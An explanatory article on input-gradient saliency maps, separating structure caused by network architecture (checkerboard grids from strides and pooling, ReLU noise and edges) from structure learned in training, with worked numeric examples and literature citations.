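# Telling architecture from learning in gradient-based explanations of neural networks

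## What an input gradient shows and where its structure can come from

An input gradient is the derivative of one output of a neural network with respect to every value of its input. For an image classifier, the output is usually the score of one class, and the gradient holds one number per pixel and colour channel. Each number is how fast the score for, say, "gazelle" would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter in that channel. These numbers, drawn as a picture, make the simplest saliency map, an image that scores each pixel's importance to an output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to deep image classifiers, taking the largest magnitude across the colour channels as the pixel's score. The idea remains standard teaching, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) covers saliency maps next to a section on whether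 such maps track what a model uses.

Saliency maps usually have structure, such as outlines, speckle, and sometimes a regular grid. Learned structure is a pattern in the gradient that appears or changes because of training, while architecture-induced structure comes from the network's layout and is present whatever the network was trained on, or before any training. The two can look alike, and a single map of one trained network isn't enough to tell them apart directly.

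### How a convolutional network computes a score

A convolutional network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a kernel slides across the array. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new array called a feature map. A layer usually has many kernels, each of which produces its own feature map. Each output therefore depends on only a few inputs, and the layer reuses the same weights at every location (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*).

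A convolution is usually followed by a ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Pooling layers shrink a feature map by replacing each small window of values with its maximum (max-pooling) or its average. The stride is the step by which a kernel or pooling window moves. A stride of 2 halves the resolution, and Dumoulin and Visin note that it is equivalent to moving the kernel one step at a time and discarding every other output. The last layers combine the resulting feature maps into class scores.

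Training adjusts a network's weights but not its architecture, which consists of the kernel sizes, the strides, the placement of the pooling layers and the choice of ReLU.

### Backpropagation runs the layers in transpose

A convolution only multiplies and adds, so we can write it as a matrix. In Dumoulin and Visin's example, a 3×3 kernel slides over a 4×4 image and gives four outputs. The matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns, and each row holds the nine kernel weights and seven zeros. Backpropagation multiplies by the transpose of this matrix, which turns four output derivatives into sixteen input derivatives along the same connections. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the general rule that if a layer computes y = Wx, backpropagation multiplies by Wᵀ.

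The other layers have equally simple rules, which Simonyan and colleagues wrote out. A ReLU passes the gradient back unchanged wherever its input was positive and sets it to zero everywhere else. Max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the position that held the maximum. So the input gradient is a chain of transposed layers, with every ReLU and pooling switch fixed as the input set it.

A network with two layers of weights is small enough to work through by hand. Take the input x = (3, 1, 2, 0) and convolve it with the kernel (1, −1) at stride 1. Each output is one value minus its right-hand neighbour:

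(3 − 1, 1 − 2, 2 − 0) = (2, −1, 2)

The ReLU turns this into (2, 0, 2). The second layer has weights (2, 4, −1), and the score is 2·2 + 4·0 − 1·2 = 2.

In the backward pass, the transpose of the second layer gives (2, 4, −1), one number per unit. The middle unit was off, so its ReLU sets the 4 to zero, leaving (2, 0, −1). The transposed convolution then adds a copy of the kernel for each unit that was on, scaled by that unit's number. This gives 2·(1, −1) on the first two inputs and −1·(1, −1) on the last two, so the input gradient is (2, −2, −1, 1). Raising the third input from 2 to 2.1 lowers the score from 2 to 1.9, which matches the gradient's third entry, −1.

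The largest weight in the network, 4, does not affect the gradient here because the middle unit is off. An input that turned this unit on would make the gradient jump.

### Six explanation methods

Most published maps use methods more elaborate than the plain gradient. The table lists the common methods for a score S and an input x, with the result of each on the small network above. The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication.

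| Method | Map | On the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∂S/∂x | (2, −2, −1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | x ⊙ ∂S/∂x | (6, −2, −2, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (x − x′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα, where x′ is a baseline input such as a black image | (6, −2, −2, 0) for x′ = 0 |
| SmoothGrad | (1/n) Σ M(x + gᵢ), the average of a map M over n copies of the input with random noise gᵢ added | (2, −2, −1, 1) while the noise is too small to flip a ReLU |
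| Guided backpropagation | backpropagation in which each ReLU also blocks negative gradients arriving from the layer above | (2, −2, 0, 0) |
| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aᵏ over all positions of feature map Aᵏ | (3.3, 0, 3.3), one value per unit |

Each variant addresses a criticism of the plain gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the input turns a sensitivity into a contribution. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. On the small network, the contributions add up to the score, 2, because the network has no constant terms.

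Integrated gradients deal with saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although only x could have raised the output. Averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline 0 to the input 2, and multiplying by the distance, gives 1. In general, the integrated gradients for an input x and baseline x′ sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

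Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed *SmoothGrad* to reduce speckle in gradient maps. They changed an image in small steps along a straight line in pixel space, with the two ends close enough to look identical to a person. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They proposed averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and using more than about 50 copies made little further difference.

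Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted a sharp picture of what excites a unit, so they devised guided backpropagation, which drops the gradients that run through units lowering its activation. Grad-CAM produces a coarser map because it stops at the last convolutional layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) got a map of only 14×14 cells for two standard networks, VGG and AlexNet. Grad-CAM also averages the gradient over positions before using it, so on the small network it gives the first and third units equal credit even though the third lowers the score. To get both detail and class-specificity, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

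### Spatial frequency and aliasing

Spatial frequency is the rate at which pixel values alternate across an image, so a fine mesh has higher frequencies than a clear sky. A pixel grid can hold at most one full cycle every two pixels, and halving the resolution halves that limit.

Detail above the new limit can still affect the sampled image. Keeping every second value of the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0, 0, 0, or 1, 1, 1, 1 if sampling starts one pixel later. The fine stripes become a flat area whose brightness depends on where sampling began. *Lecture 4* (Zhu, 2025) describes this effect, called aliasing, as high frequencies appearing as low ones.

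Ordinary network layers do the same. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) applies max-pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 to the row [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1], which gives [0, 1, 0, 1]. Shifting the row by one pixel changes the output to [1, 1, 1, 1]. Zhang split max-pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every other result, and put a blur between them. The two outputs become [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], which are much closer together. Anti-aliasing means removing detail too fine for the new resolution before downsampling, and the usual strided layers in convolutional networks do little or none of it.

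"Frequency" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. Spatial frequency describes how values vary across the pixels of a single map. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) instead uses "frequency" to describe how fast the network's output varies as the input changes, and shows that differentiation amplifies the fast variation while averaging over perturbed inputs damps it.

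### Four sources of structure

The pattern in a saliency map can come from the input image, the architecture, the random draw of initial weights, or training.

The input image affects a map most obviously when a method multiplies the gradient by the image. Smilkov and colleagues warned that a black-and-white edge in the image can then produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. If black is coded as zero, the product is zero at every black pixel, so a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, however much the network relies on it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the strength of this effect by multiplying the image by random vectors instead of the gradient. The image's structure dominated the product, especially for sparse images such as handwritten digits on an empty background. The image also shapes the plain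 gradient, though less obviously, by determining which ReLUs are active and which values max pooling selects.

The architecture's strides and pooling leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) and *Saliency strikes back* (2023) both report. Its depth and ReLUs add noise. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) reports that the gradient of an untrained 24-layer ReLU network varies like white noise as the input moves along a line.

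Initial weights are random, and different seeds can give very different networks. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) illustrates this with a measure unrelated to gradients. It counts simplices, the building blocks of a geometric object constructed from a network and a set of inputs. For one small architecture and one set of inputs, three untrained networks that differed only in their seed gave counts between 8 and 419. A single untrained network may therefore be an unusual case to compare with a trained one. The initial weights also matter after training, because training starts from them, and two runs on the same data can end in different functions.

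Comparing networks trained in different ways provides evidence that training shapes gradients. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images deliberately perturbed to fool it, tends to give sparser maps that look more sensible to people. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) explains the sparsity for two-layer ReLU networks. It proves that a regularised training problem related to adversarial training favours classifiers whose gradients have a small average sum of absolute values, and such gradients concentrate on few inputs. The proof does not cover adversarial training in its original form.

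These sources interact to produce the gradient. In the small network's gradient, (2, −2, −1, 1), the input determined that the middle unit stayed off. The layout determined that each active unit contributes values at two neighbouring inputs, and that both pairs of values have the same shape up to a scale factor. The weights, which in a real network come from both random initialisation and training, set the values themselves. No part of the result comes from one source alone, so subtracting an "architecture map" from a trained network's map does not isolate what was learned. An experimenter can, however, hold some of the sources fixed, vary another, and measure how the gradient changes.

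### Two meanings of "artifact"

Researchers call all sorts of things in saliency maps artifacts, and the word covers two situations that need different remedies.

An artifact can be a pattern that the explanation method adds and that misrepresents the network. Guided backpropagation gives (2, −2, 0, 0) on the small network. Read as sensitivities, these values imply that the third and fourth inputs have no effect on the score, but the check above showed that the third does. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge in a figure caption that the method does not compute a true gradient "but rather an imputed version". An edge that gradient times input copies from the picture is false in the same way if the reader takes it as something the network is sensitive to.

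An artifact can also be a pattern that is true of the network's function but that the network never learned. *Model Stitching and Visualization* (2023) describes an extreme case in two widely used networks, ResNet34 and ResNet50, which use a convolution with a 1×1 kernel and a stride of 2. This layer reads one position in four, so the other three quarters receive no gradient through it. The zero gradients are accurate, because changing a skipped position cannot change the layer's output, whatever the training data. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) makes a similar observation about B-cos networks, which are designed so that the computation for a given input can be written as a single linear map and the explanation read off that map. Distortions from strided downsampling enter the map and appear "directly and faithfully" in the explanation.

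Sundararajan and colleagues noted that two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs have the same gradients, however differently they are built. The architecture can therefore affect the plain gradient only through the function the network computes. Apart from rounding errors, any grid or noise it leaves there reflects how the output responds to the input, and it's a mistake to blame the explanation method for it.

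A better explanation method is needed if the current one added a false pattern. But if the pattern is a real property of the function but didn't come from training, a method that removes it makes the picture cleaner while describing the function less accurately. Finding out what the network learned then requires comparing it with a second network.

Examining a single map more closely won't show which case it is. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that one cannot know beforehand whether the noise in a map reflects a truth about how the network classifies or something more superficial. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical evaluation they could think of failed to distinguish between the effects of perturbing the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

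### What a map can be used to claim

How much the source of a map's structure matters depends on what the map is used for. For example, if a map for the class "zebra" highlights the stripes, a reader might conclude that changing those pixels would change the zebra score, that training taught the network to rely on stripes, or that stripes distinguish zebras in the photographs and the highlighted region is where the zebra stands.

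The conclusion about the score concerns this function at this input. It is valid even if the gradient's structure comes from the architecture, because a derivative is correct regardless of how the weights were obtained. However, it applies only to small changes, as the saturation example showed, and it fails if the method has added something false.

The conclusion about training is a causal claim. It implies that, with the same architecture and photograph but no training, the map would not have highlighted the stripes, or not in the same way. The confound matters here because stripes are full of sharp edges, and Adebayo and colleagues showed that even a single random convolution followed by a ReLU can give a gradient that looks like the output of an edge detector. Outlined stripes are therefore roughly what one should expect from an untrained network, so the map may be accurate in every pixel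 and still be no evidence that training produced the pattern.

A claim about the data requires both that the pattern came from training and that training picked up a regularity that is really in the data. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they matched those labels on more than 95% of the training images, though they did no better than chance on new images. Training had certainly changed these networks, but it could not have taught them the link between images and their correct labels. The researchers give a medical example. If an explanation stays the same after someone randomly assigns diagnoses to CT scans, it did not explain anything about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

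A saliency map that mostly follows outlines will often locate an object, because objects have outlines. Accurate boxes are therefore weak evidence that the network learned what the object looks like. Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with a network trained only on image labels. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations. That result is respectable, and it may be enough for someone who only wants boxes. Adebayo and colleagues similarly argued that a map reflecting only the architecture is suitable only for tasks where knowing the architecture is sufficient by itself.

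## Predicting the grid that strides and pooling leave in a gradient

The regular grid is the easiest part of the architecture's contribution to predict. It depends on kernel sizes, strides and pooling windows, so a list of a network's layers is enough to work out where the grid will fall and roughly how strong it will be before training.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explained the grid by studying image-generating networks, many of which produced pictures covered in a fine checkerboard. These networks enlarge a small array into a picture with transposed convolutions, which add up scaled copies of a kernel. Where the copies overlap unevenly, some pixels receive more contributions than their neighbours. The checkerboard appeared even in the output of generators with random weights, so it did not need training to appear. It vanished, both before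 and after training, when the generators instead enlarged the array by repeating its values and then applied an ordinary convolution.

Backpropagation through a classifier also uses transposed convolutions, so its gradients should show the same pattern. Odena and colleagues pointed to DeepDream, a program that repeatedly changes an image along a network's gradient to strengthen the network's responses. Severe artifacts built up when the image stayed in one position, and shifting it by a different amount at each step reduced them. The grid stays fixed relative to the network's input, so shifting the image spreads the grid over different pixels of the image and partly cancels it.

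### Counting the outputs that each input feeds

When a kernel of size 3 moves with a stride of 2 along a row of inputs numbered from 0, the first output uses inputs 0, 1 and 2, the second uses 2, 3 and 4, and the third uses 4, 5 and 6. Away from the edges, every even-numbered input feeds two outputs and every odd-numbered input feeds one. The backward pass adds one term to an input's gradient for each output that input feeds, so the number of terms alternates between 2 and 1 along the row.

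In an image, the number of outputs a pixel feeds is its row count times its column count. A pixel in an even row and an even column feeds 2 × 2 = 4 outputs, a pixel with one even and one odd coordinate feeds 2, and a pixel with two odd coordinates feeds 1. This block of four counts (4 and 2 in the top row, 2 and 1 in the bottom row) repeats across the image.

For a kernel of size k and stride s, an input whose position has remainder r when divided by s feeds ⌈(k − r)/s⌉ outputs along that axis, where the brackets mean rounding up. The counts are all equal exactly when s divides k. Padding the image changes which positions have the high counts, but not the counts themselves. With the usual padding of one pixel for a size-3 kernel, the high counts fall on the odd rows and columns.

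A strided layer computes a convolution and then drops some of the outputs. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that the dropping step has nothing to learn. In the backward pass, this step inserts zeros where the outputs were dropped, and the transposed convolution then spreads the remaining values over the gaps (Shu, 2026, *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*). Training can change how well the kernel fills the gaps, but it can't stop the layer from creating them.

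### From counts to gradient sizes

A pixel that collects four terms does not necessarily have four times the gradient, because terms of opposite sign cancel. Random weights make the typical size easy to calculate. Write the gradient at input i as

gᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢ₋₂ⱼ hⱼ

where hⱼ is the derivative arriving at output j, w holds the kernel weights, and the sum runs over the nᵢ outputs that input i feeds. Suppose that the weights are independent of each other and of the h values, with mean zero and variance σ², and that each h has mean square v. Squaring the sum gives nᵢ squared terms, each with an expected value of σ²v. It also gives cross terms, such as 2w₀w₂h₀h₁ for input 2, whose expected value is zero because w₀ and w₂ are independent and average zero. So

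Var(gᵢ) = nᵢσ²v.

The variance of the gradient is proportional to the count, so its typical size is proportional to the square root of the count. For the size-3, stride-2 layer, the counts 1, 2, 2 and 4 give typical sizes in the ratio 1 : √2 : √2 : 2. Using more kernels multiplies the number of terms at every pixel by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived the stride-1 case in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* while looking for initial weights that stop gradients from growing or shrinking through a deep ReLU network. For d kernels of size k × k, one layer multiplies the gradient's variance by ½k²d times the variance of the weights. The ½ appears because a ReLU blocks the gradient about half the time. The k² is the number of outputs per kernel that each input feeds at stride 1, and at stride 2 the overlap count replaces it.

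The calculation assumes the weights are independent of the gradients from later layers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this holds for networks without nonlinear units but generally fails otherwise, since the weights also affect which ReLUs are on. The ratio is therefore an approximation for an untrained ReLU network and only a baseline for a trained one, because training makes the weights depend on each other.

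Odena and colleagues put the unevenness in two dimensions at a factor of four, which is the ratio of the counts. The gradient itself would differ by a factor of four if all the terms had the same sign and size, but with random signs the expected factor is two.

### Other kernel sizes

The same rule applies to the other common layers. The last column gives typical gradient sizes when the weights are random, starting with the pixel that feeds the most outputs.

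| Kernel size and stride | Outputs fed along a row | Typical sizes in a 2×2 block |
|---|---|---|
| Size 1, stride 2 | 1, 0 | 1 : 0 : 0 : 0 |
| Size 2, stride 2 | 1, 1 | equal |
| Size 3, stride 2 | 2, 1 | 2 : 1.4 : 1.4 : 1 |
| Size 4, stride 2 | 2, 2 | equal |
| Size 7, stride 2 | 4, 3 | 4 : 3.5 : 3.5 : 3 |

Larger odd kernels leave weaker grids, since one extra output matters less when each input already feeds several.

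A 1×1 convolution with stride 2 skips three of every four input positions, so those positions receive gradient only through other paths. In a ResNet, a shortcut carries each block's input past its main convolutions and gives the gradient a second path back. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes a ResNet design in which each block that halves the resolution starts its main path with a 1×1 convolution of stride 2 and has another on the shortcut. Both convolutions use the same quarter of the positions, so the gradient at the block's input is exactly zero at the other three quarters.

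ResNet34 instead has a 3×3 convolution of stride 2 on the main path, which reaches every position. Adding the counts for the two paths would still predict the wrong grid, because their weights have different variances. He initialization makes the variance of a k×k kernel's weights inversely proportional to k², so a 1×1 weight starts with nine times the variance of a 3×3 weight when both layers have the same number of kernels. With the usual padding, the shortcut uses the position that feeds only one output of the 3×3 layer. If equally strong gradients arrive on both paths, the relative gradient variances in each 2×2 block are 1 + 9 = 10 at that position and 2, 2 and 4 at the others, so the weakest position for the 3×3 layer alone becomes the strongest when the shortcut is included.

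Two networks with the same strides neglect the same input positions, so comparing images with one can hide errors that the other leaves at those positions. *Model Stitching and Visualization* reports an experiment that reconstructed images by gradient descent and used a second network to compare them with the originals. The reconstructions scored relatively better when both networks downsampled with strided convolutions.

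### Grids from evenly overlapping kernels

When the stride divides the kernel size, the gradient has the same variance at every pixel over random draws of the weights. But a single network has only one draw, so its gradient can still form a grid. With a 2×2 kernel and a stride of 2, the top-left pixel of every block is multiplied by the top-left weight, and the bottom-right pixel by the bottom-right weight. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an example with the weights 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. The gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels of every block and −1 at the fourth, so a regular grid appears without any uneven overlap.

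*Checkerboard artifact free sub-pixel convolution* (Aitken, Ledig and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens at random initialisation in networks that enlarge images. The large kernel is equivalent to a set of smaller kernels, one for each position in the repeating block. Standard initialisation draws these independently, so neighbouring pixels receive differently weighted sums of the same values. Copying one random small kernel to every position removed the grid from the untrained network's output.

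Comparing several untrained networks can distinguish the two causes. The strong pixels in an overlap grid are in the same places for every seed, while the grid from independent small kernels changes from seed to seed. Averaging the squared gradient over many seeds therefore preserves the overlap grid and smooths out the other.

### Max-pooling and average-pooling

Pooling with a 2×2 window and a stride of 2 also has even overlap, but max-pooling distributes the gradient unevenly. Suppose the window holds the values 3, 1, 2 and 0, and a gradient of 8 arrives from the next layer. Max-pooling sends all 8 to the position that held the 3 and nothing to the others, while average-pooling sends 2 to each position.

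Three quarters of the positions below a 2×2 max-pooling layer therefore have zero gradient, as they do below a 1×1 convolution of stride 2, but with max pooling the image determines which quarter remains. If each corner of the window holds the maximum equally often, the non-zero positions vary from window to window, and an average over many images shows no grid. Where the feature map rises steadily towards one corner, that corner holds the maximum in each window, and the non-zero values form a regular grid.

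In DeepDream images, Odena and colleagues saw a less organised fine pattern alongside the checkerboard and believed that max-pooling caused it. *Saliency strikes back* reports a clear checkerboard in the gradients of a ResNet50 below its max-pooling layers, and a weaker one after a switch to average-pooling. The switch also replaced the strided convolutions, so it does not isolate the effect of max-pooling. VGG16 is a better test because it downsamples only by max-pooling. Its checkerboard disappeared with average-pooling. Spectral measurements showed less fine detail with a max-pooling stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, but little difference between strides of 2 and 4.

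Many ResNets use a 3×3 max-pooling window with a stride of 2, so the windows overlap and each position lies in one, two or four of them. If all nine positions in a window are equally likely to hold its maximum, a position in n windows holds the maximum in n/9 of them on average. The gradient's variance is then proportional to n, which gives the same 1 : 2 : 2 : 4 pattern as the size-3 convolution.

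Average-pooling with 2×2 windows passes the same gradient value to all four pixels of a window, rather than making some stronger than others. The gradient just below the layer is therefore made of flat squares with steps between them, though earlier layers may smooth these steps.

### Stacked layers

A strided layer deep in the network works on an array that earlier layers have shrunk. After one stride-2 layer, neighbouring positions are two pixels apart in the image, and after two such layers they are four apart. The grids of the first, second and third stride-2 layers therefore repeat every 2, 4 and 8 pixels. Odena and colleagues saw this in generators, where transposed convolutions in the last two layers left patterns with periods of 2 and 4 pixels, while using one only in the last layer left just the 2-pixel pattern.

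You can predict the combined pattern for random weights by working back from the deepest strided layer towards the image. At each layer, the relative variance at an input is the sum of the relative variances at the outputs it feeds. With two size-3, stride-2 layers, the deeper one leaves relative variances of 2, 1, 2, 1 at its input. An odd-numbered pixel feeds one of these positions and gets either 2 or 1, while an even-numbered pixel feeds two neighbouring positions and gets 2 + 1 = 3.

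| Number of size-3, stride-2 layers | Relative variance along a row | Strongest to weakest gradient in an image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 2 : 1 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 3, 1 | 3 : 1 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 | 5 : 1 |

Stride-1 convolutions between the strided layers weaken the pattern. Luo and colleagues showed that, for these convolutions, each position's variance is the sum of the variances in a window of the layer above. A window of 3 turns 2, 1, 2, 1 into 4, 5, 4, 5, so the ratio of strong to weak drops from 2 to 1.25 and the strong and weak positions swap. A second such layer gives 14, 13, 14, 13, which is almost flat. A window of 4 gives 6 everywhere, which agrees with Odena and colleagues' remark that a stride-1 layer can remove patterns whose period divides its kernel size.

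The first layers of a ResNet are a 7×7 convolution and a 3×3 max-pooling layer, both with a stride of 2. The pooling layer leaves gradient variances that alternate between 2 and 1, in relative terms, along a row. Each image pixel feeds three or four neighbouring outputs of the convolution, so the relative variances along a row of the image repeat as 6, 5, 6, 4. The strongest pixel in each 4×4 block should typically have 1.5 times the gradient of the weakest. *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling* (2022) counts four stride-2 convolutions and one stride-2 max-pooling layer in both ResNet18 and ResNet50, so three more stride-2 convolutions follow and could add patterns with periods of 8, 16 and 32 pixels. The stride-1 convolutions inside the blocks dampen these longer patterns, though part of them passes through the shortcuts unchanged.

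This could explain why Herdt and colleagues found smooth maps at the input of a trained ResNet34 but strong checkerboards in maps computed at its hidden layers. A hidden layer can lie directly below a 3×3 or 1×1 convolution of stride 2, while the last step back to the image goes through a 7×7 kernel, which leaves a weak grid.

Counting paths also predicts a larger pattern when the output is a single unit deep in the network. Central pixels reach that unit along more paths than outer pixels do. Two size-3, stride-1 layers give path counts of 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and Luo and colleagues proved that the shape approaches a Gaussian curve as layers are added. Training can change the curve's width. In a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, training widened the region with a noticeable gradient from about 100 pixels to almost 150, still well short of the 505-pixel width that the unit could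 in principle respond to.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16×16 pixels, and applies the same linear map to each patch before later layers combine information across patches. For 16×16 patches, this map is a convolution with a kernel size and stride of 16. The patches do not overlap, so every pixel has the same count and there is no overlap grid.

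The gradient can still contain a pattern that repeats from patch to patch, because each position within a patch has its own weights. It can also jump at a patch border, where neighbouring pixels are multiplied by weights from opposite ends of the kernel. *Saliency strikes back* reports that filtering fine detail out of the gradient helped less for a vision transformer than for convolutional networks, and suggests that this is because the transformer lacks max-pooling and strides. But cutting an image into patches is itself a strided operation, so the more likely reason is that the transformer has no max-pooling and no uneven overlap.

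Some transformers shrink their arrays in stages, as convolutional networks do. One of them, Swin, computes attention within local windows. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes a fine texture aligned with these windows in Swin's gradient maps, based on visual inspection and not measurement. The same benchmark also reports large squares in the Grad-CAM maps of Swin, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S. All three networks end in a 7×7 feature map, which Grad-CAM enlarges 32 times to cover a 224×224 image. The coarse resolution explains the squares, because their edges match the cells of that map and they also appear in PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, which don't have Swin's shifted windows.

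### What training does to the grid

Training can in principle cancel an overlap grid. Suppose a size-3 kernel has weights (a, b, c) and a stride of 2, and a gradient of 1 arrives at every output. The even-numbered inputs receive a + c and the odd-numbered inputs receive b. The kernel (1, 2, 1) gives 2 everywhere, so no grid appears.

Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, give the general condition. The kernel must be the convolution of a block of ones, as wide as the stride, with some other kernel. For example, (1, 2, 1) is (1, 1) convolved with (1, 1). A 3×3 kernel that meets the condition at stride 2 has four free weights instead of nine. Kinoshita and Kiya argue that optimisation is unlikely to satisfy the condition exactly, so they insert a fixed smoothing layer before the stride.

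Odena and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from working with image generators. The networks could have learned to balance the overlaps, but doing so rules out many useful kernels and is harder when several channels interact. In practice, it was hard to train the networks to avoid the pattern completely.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, found that the grid also persists in trained classifiers. For ResNets and related networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they averaged the positive part of the input gradient over many images. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one image, and a checkerboard remained, both for a unit in the middle of a deep layer and for the network's output. They traced it to odd-sized kernels with a stride of 2, and concluded that gradient-based maps are suitable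 for finding the pixels that contribute to an output but not for judging how important a pixel is in itself.

They then added a row and a column of zeros to each of these kernels to make its size even, and trained the networks further on a smaller set of photographs. The checkerboard disappeared. The added zeros do not change what the network computes, so it was the further training that removed the pattern, using the extra weights that the larger kernels provided.

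The uneven sensitivity also affected performance. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about one percentage point in the networks with even-sized kernels, from 95.3% to 94.1% for ResNet-101. But ResNet-101 with even-sized kernels learned faster to tell whether a small square at a random place in a picture was black or red, reaching 90% accuracy after about 10 passes through the training data, compared with 28 for the original layout. Odena and colleagues had also suggested that the strong pixels might make networks easier to fool with small perturbations, but they did not test this.

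A network whose kernels overlap evenly can still have a grid in its gradient after training. Odena and colleagues found that generators with evenly overlapping kernels often learned weights that produced similar, though milder, patterns. Aitken and colleagues observed that training can also undo differences in the initial weights. When the small kernels started as copies of each other, the full kernels looked much smoother at first, but after 8 million training steps the kernels from the different methods had converged to similar patterns. So if a trained network with evenly overlapping kernels shows a grid, the layout alone does not explain it. A grid in the same network before training also does not prove that the later one is left over from initialisation.

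In an experiment by Odena and colleagues, one network learned a grid that originated in another network's architecture. They used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images by following the gradient of a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. The generator had no built-in tendency for or against checkerboards. Its images developed a strong pattern with a period of 2 when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but only a very mild one when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

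## Predicting the noise and the edges that ReLU units leave in a gradient

A list of a network's layers is enough to predict the grid. The effect of the ReLUs also depends on the picture, which determines which units are on, but it still follows a pattern. Before training, the gradient of a shallow convolutional network with ReLUs outlines the edges in the picture, while the gradient of a deep one tends to look like noise.

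### A network that is linear in pieces

For a given input, every ReLU is either on or off. As long as no unit changes state, the network is linear in its input, so its gradient stays constant. Inputs that share an on-off pattern form a region, and the gradient jumps at the border between two regions. Max-pooling adds borders where the maximum moves to another position.

The small network worked through earlier has such a border. For the input (3, 1, 2, 0), its score was 2 and its gradient was (2, −2, −1, 1). The middle unit computes the second input minus the third, so it turns on when the third input drops below 1. The gradient then becomes (2, 2, −5, 1). The score approaches 3 from both sides of the border, but the derivative for the second input changes sign and the derivative for the third becomes five times as large.

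The number of regions, and so of borders between them, can grow exponentially with the number of layers in a network, but only polynomially with the number of units in each layer (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017, *The Shattered Gradients Problem*).

### Why an untrained filter outlines edges

Adebayo and colleagues explained the outlines with a network that has a single 3×3 filter with random weights. The network slides the filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. With the filter's weights written as w and its rows and columns numbered −1, 0 and 1, the score is

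S = Σᵢⱼ ReLU(zᵢⱼ), where zᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ wₖₗ xᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the unit at position (i, j) is on and 0 if it is off. Each pixel away from the border of the image feeds nine units, one through each weight, so

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ wₖₗ aᵢ₋ₖ,ⱼ₋ₗ

The gradient at a pixel is therefore the sum of the weights that lead to active units. Pixel values affect it only by turning units on or off. Nine units have 2⁹ = 512 on-off patterns, so the map can contain at most 512 different values, no matter how many shades the picture has.

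For example, take this filter:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Centre | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | −1 |

We apply the filter to a picture with a dark left half (value 1) and a bright right half (value 5). All rows of the picture are the same, so only the filter's column sums (2, 2 and −3) matter. The table shows part of one row across the edge, and the dark and bright areas continue beyond its ends.

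| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 1 | −11 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit on (1) or off (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

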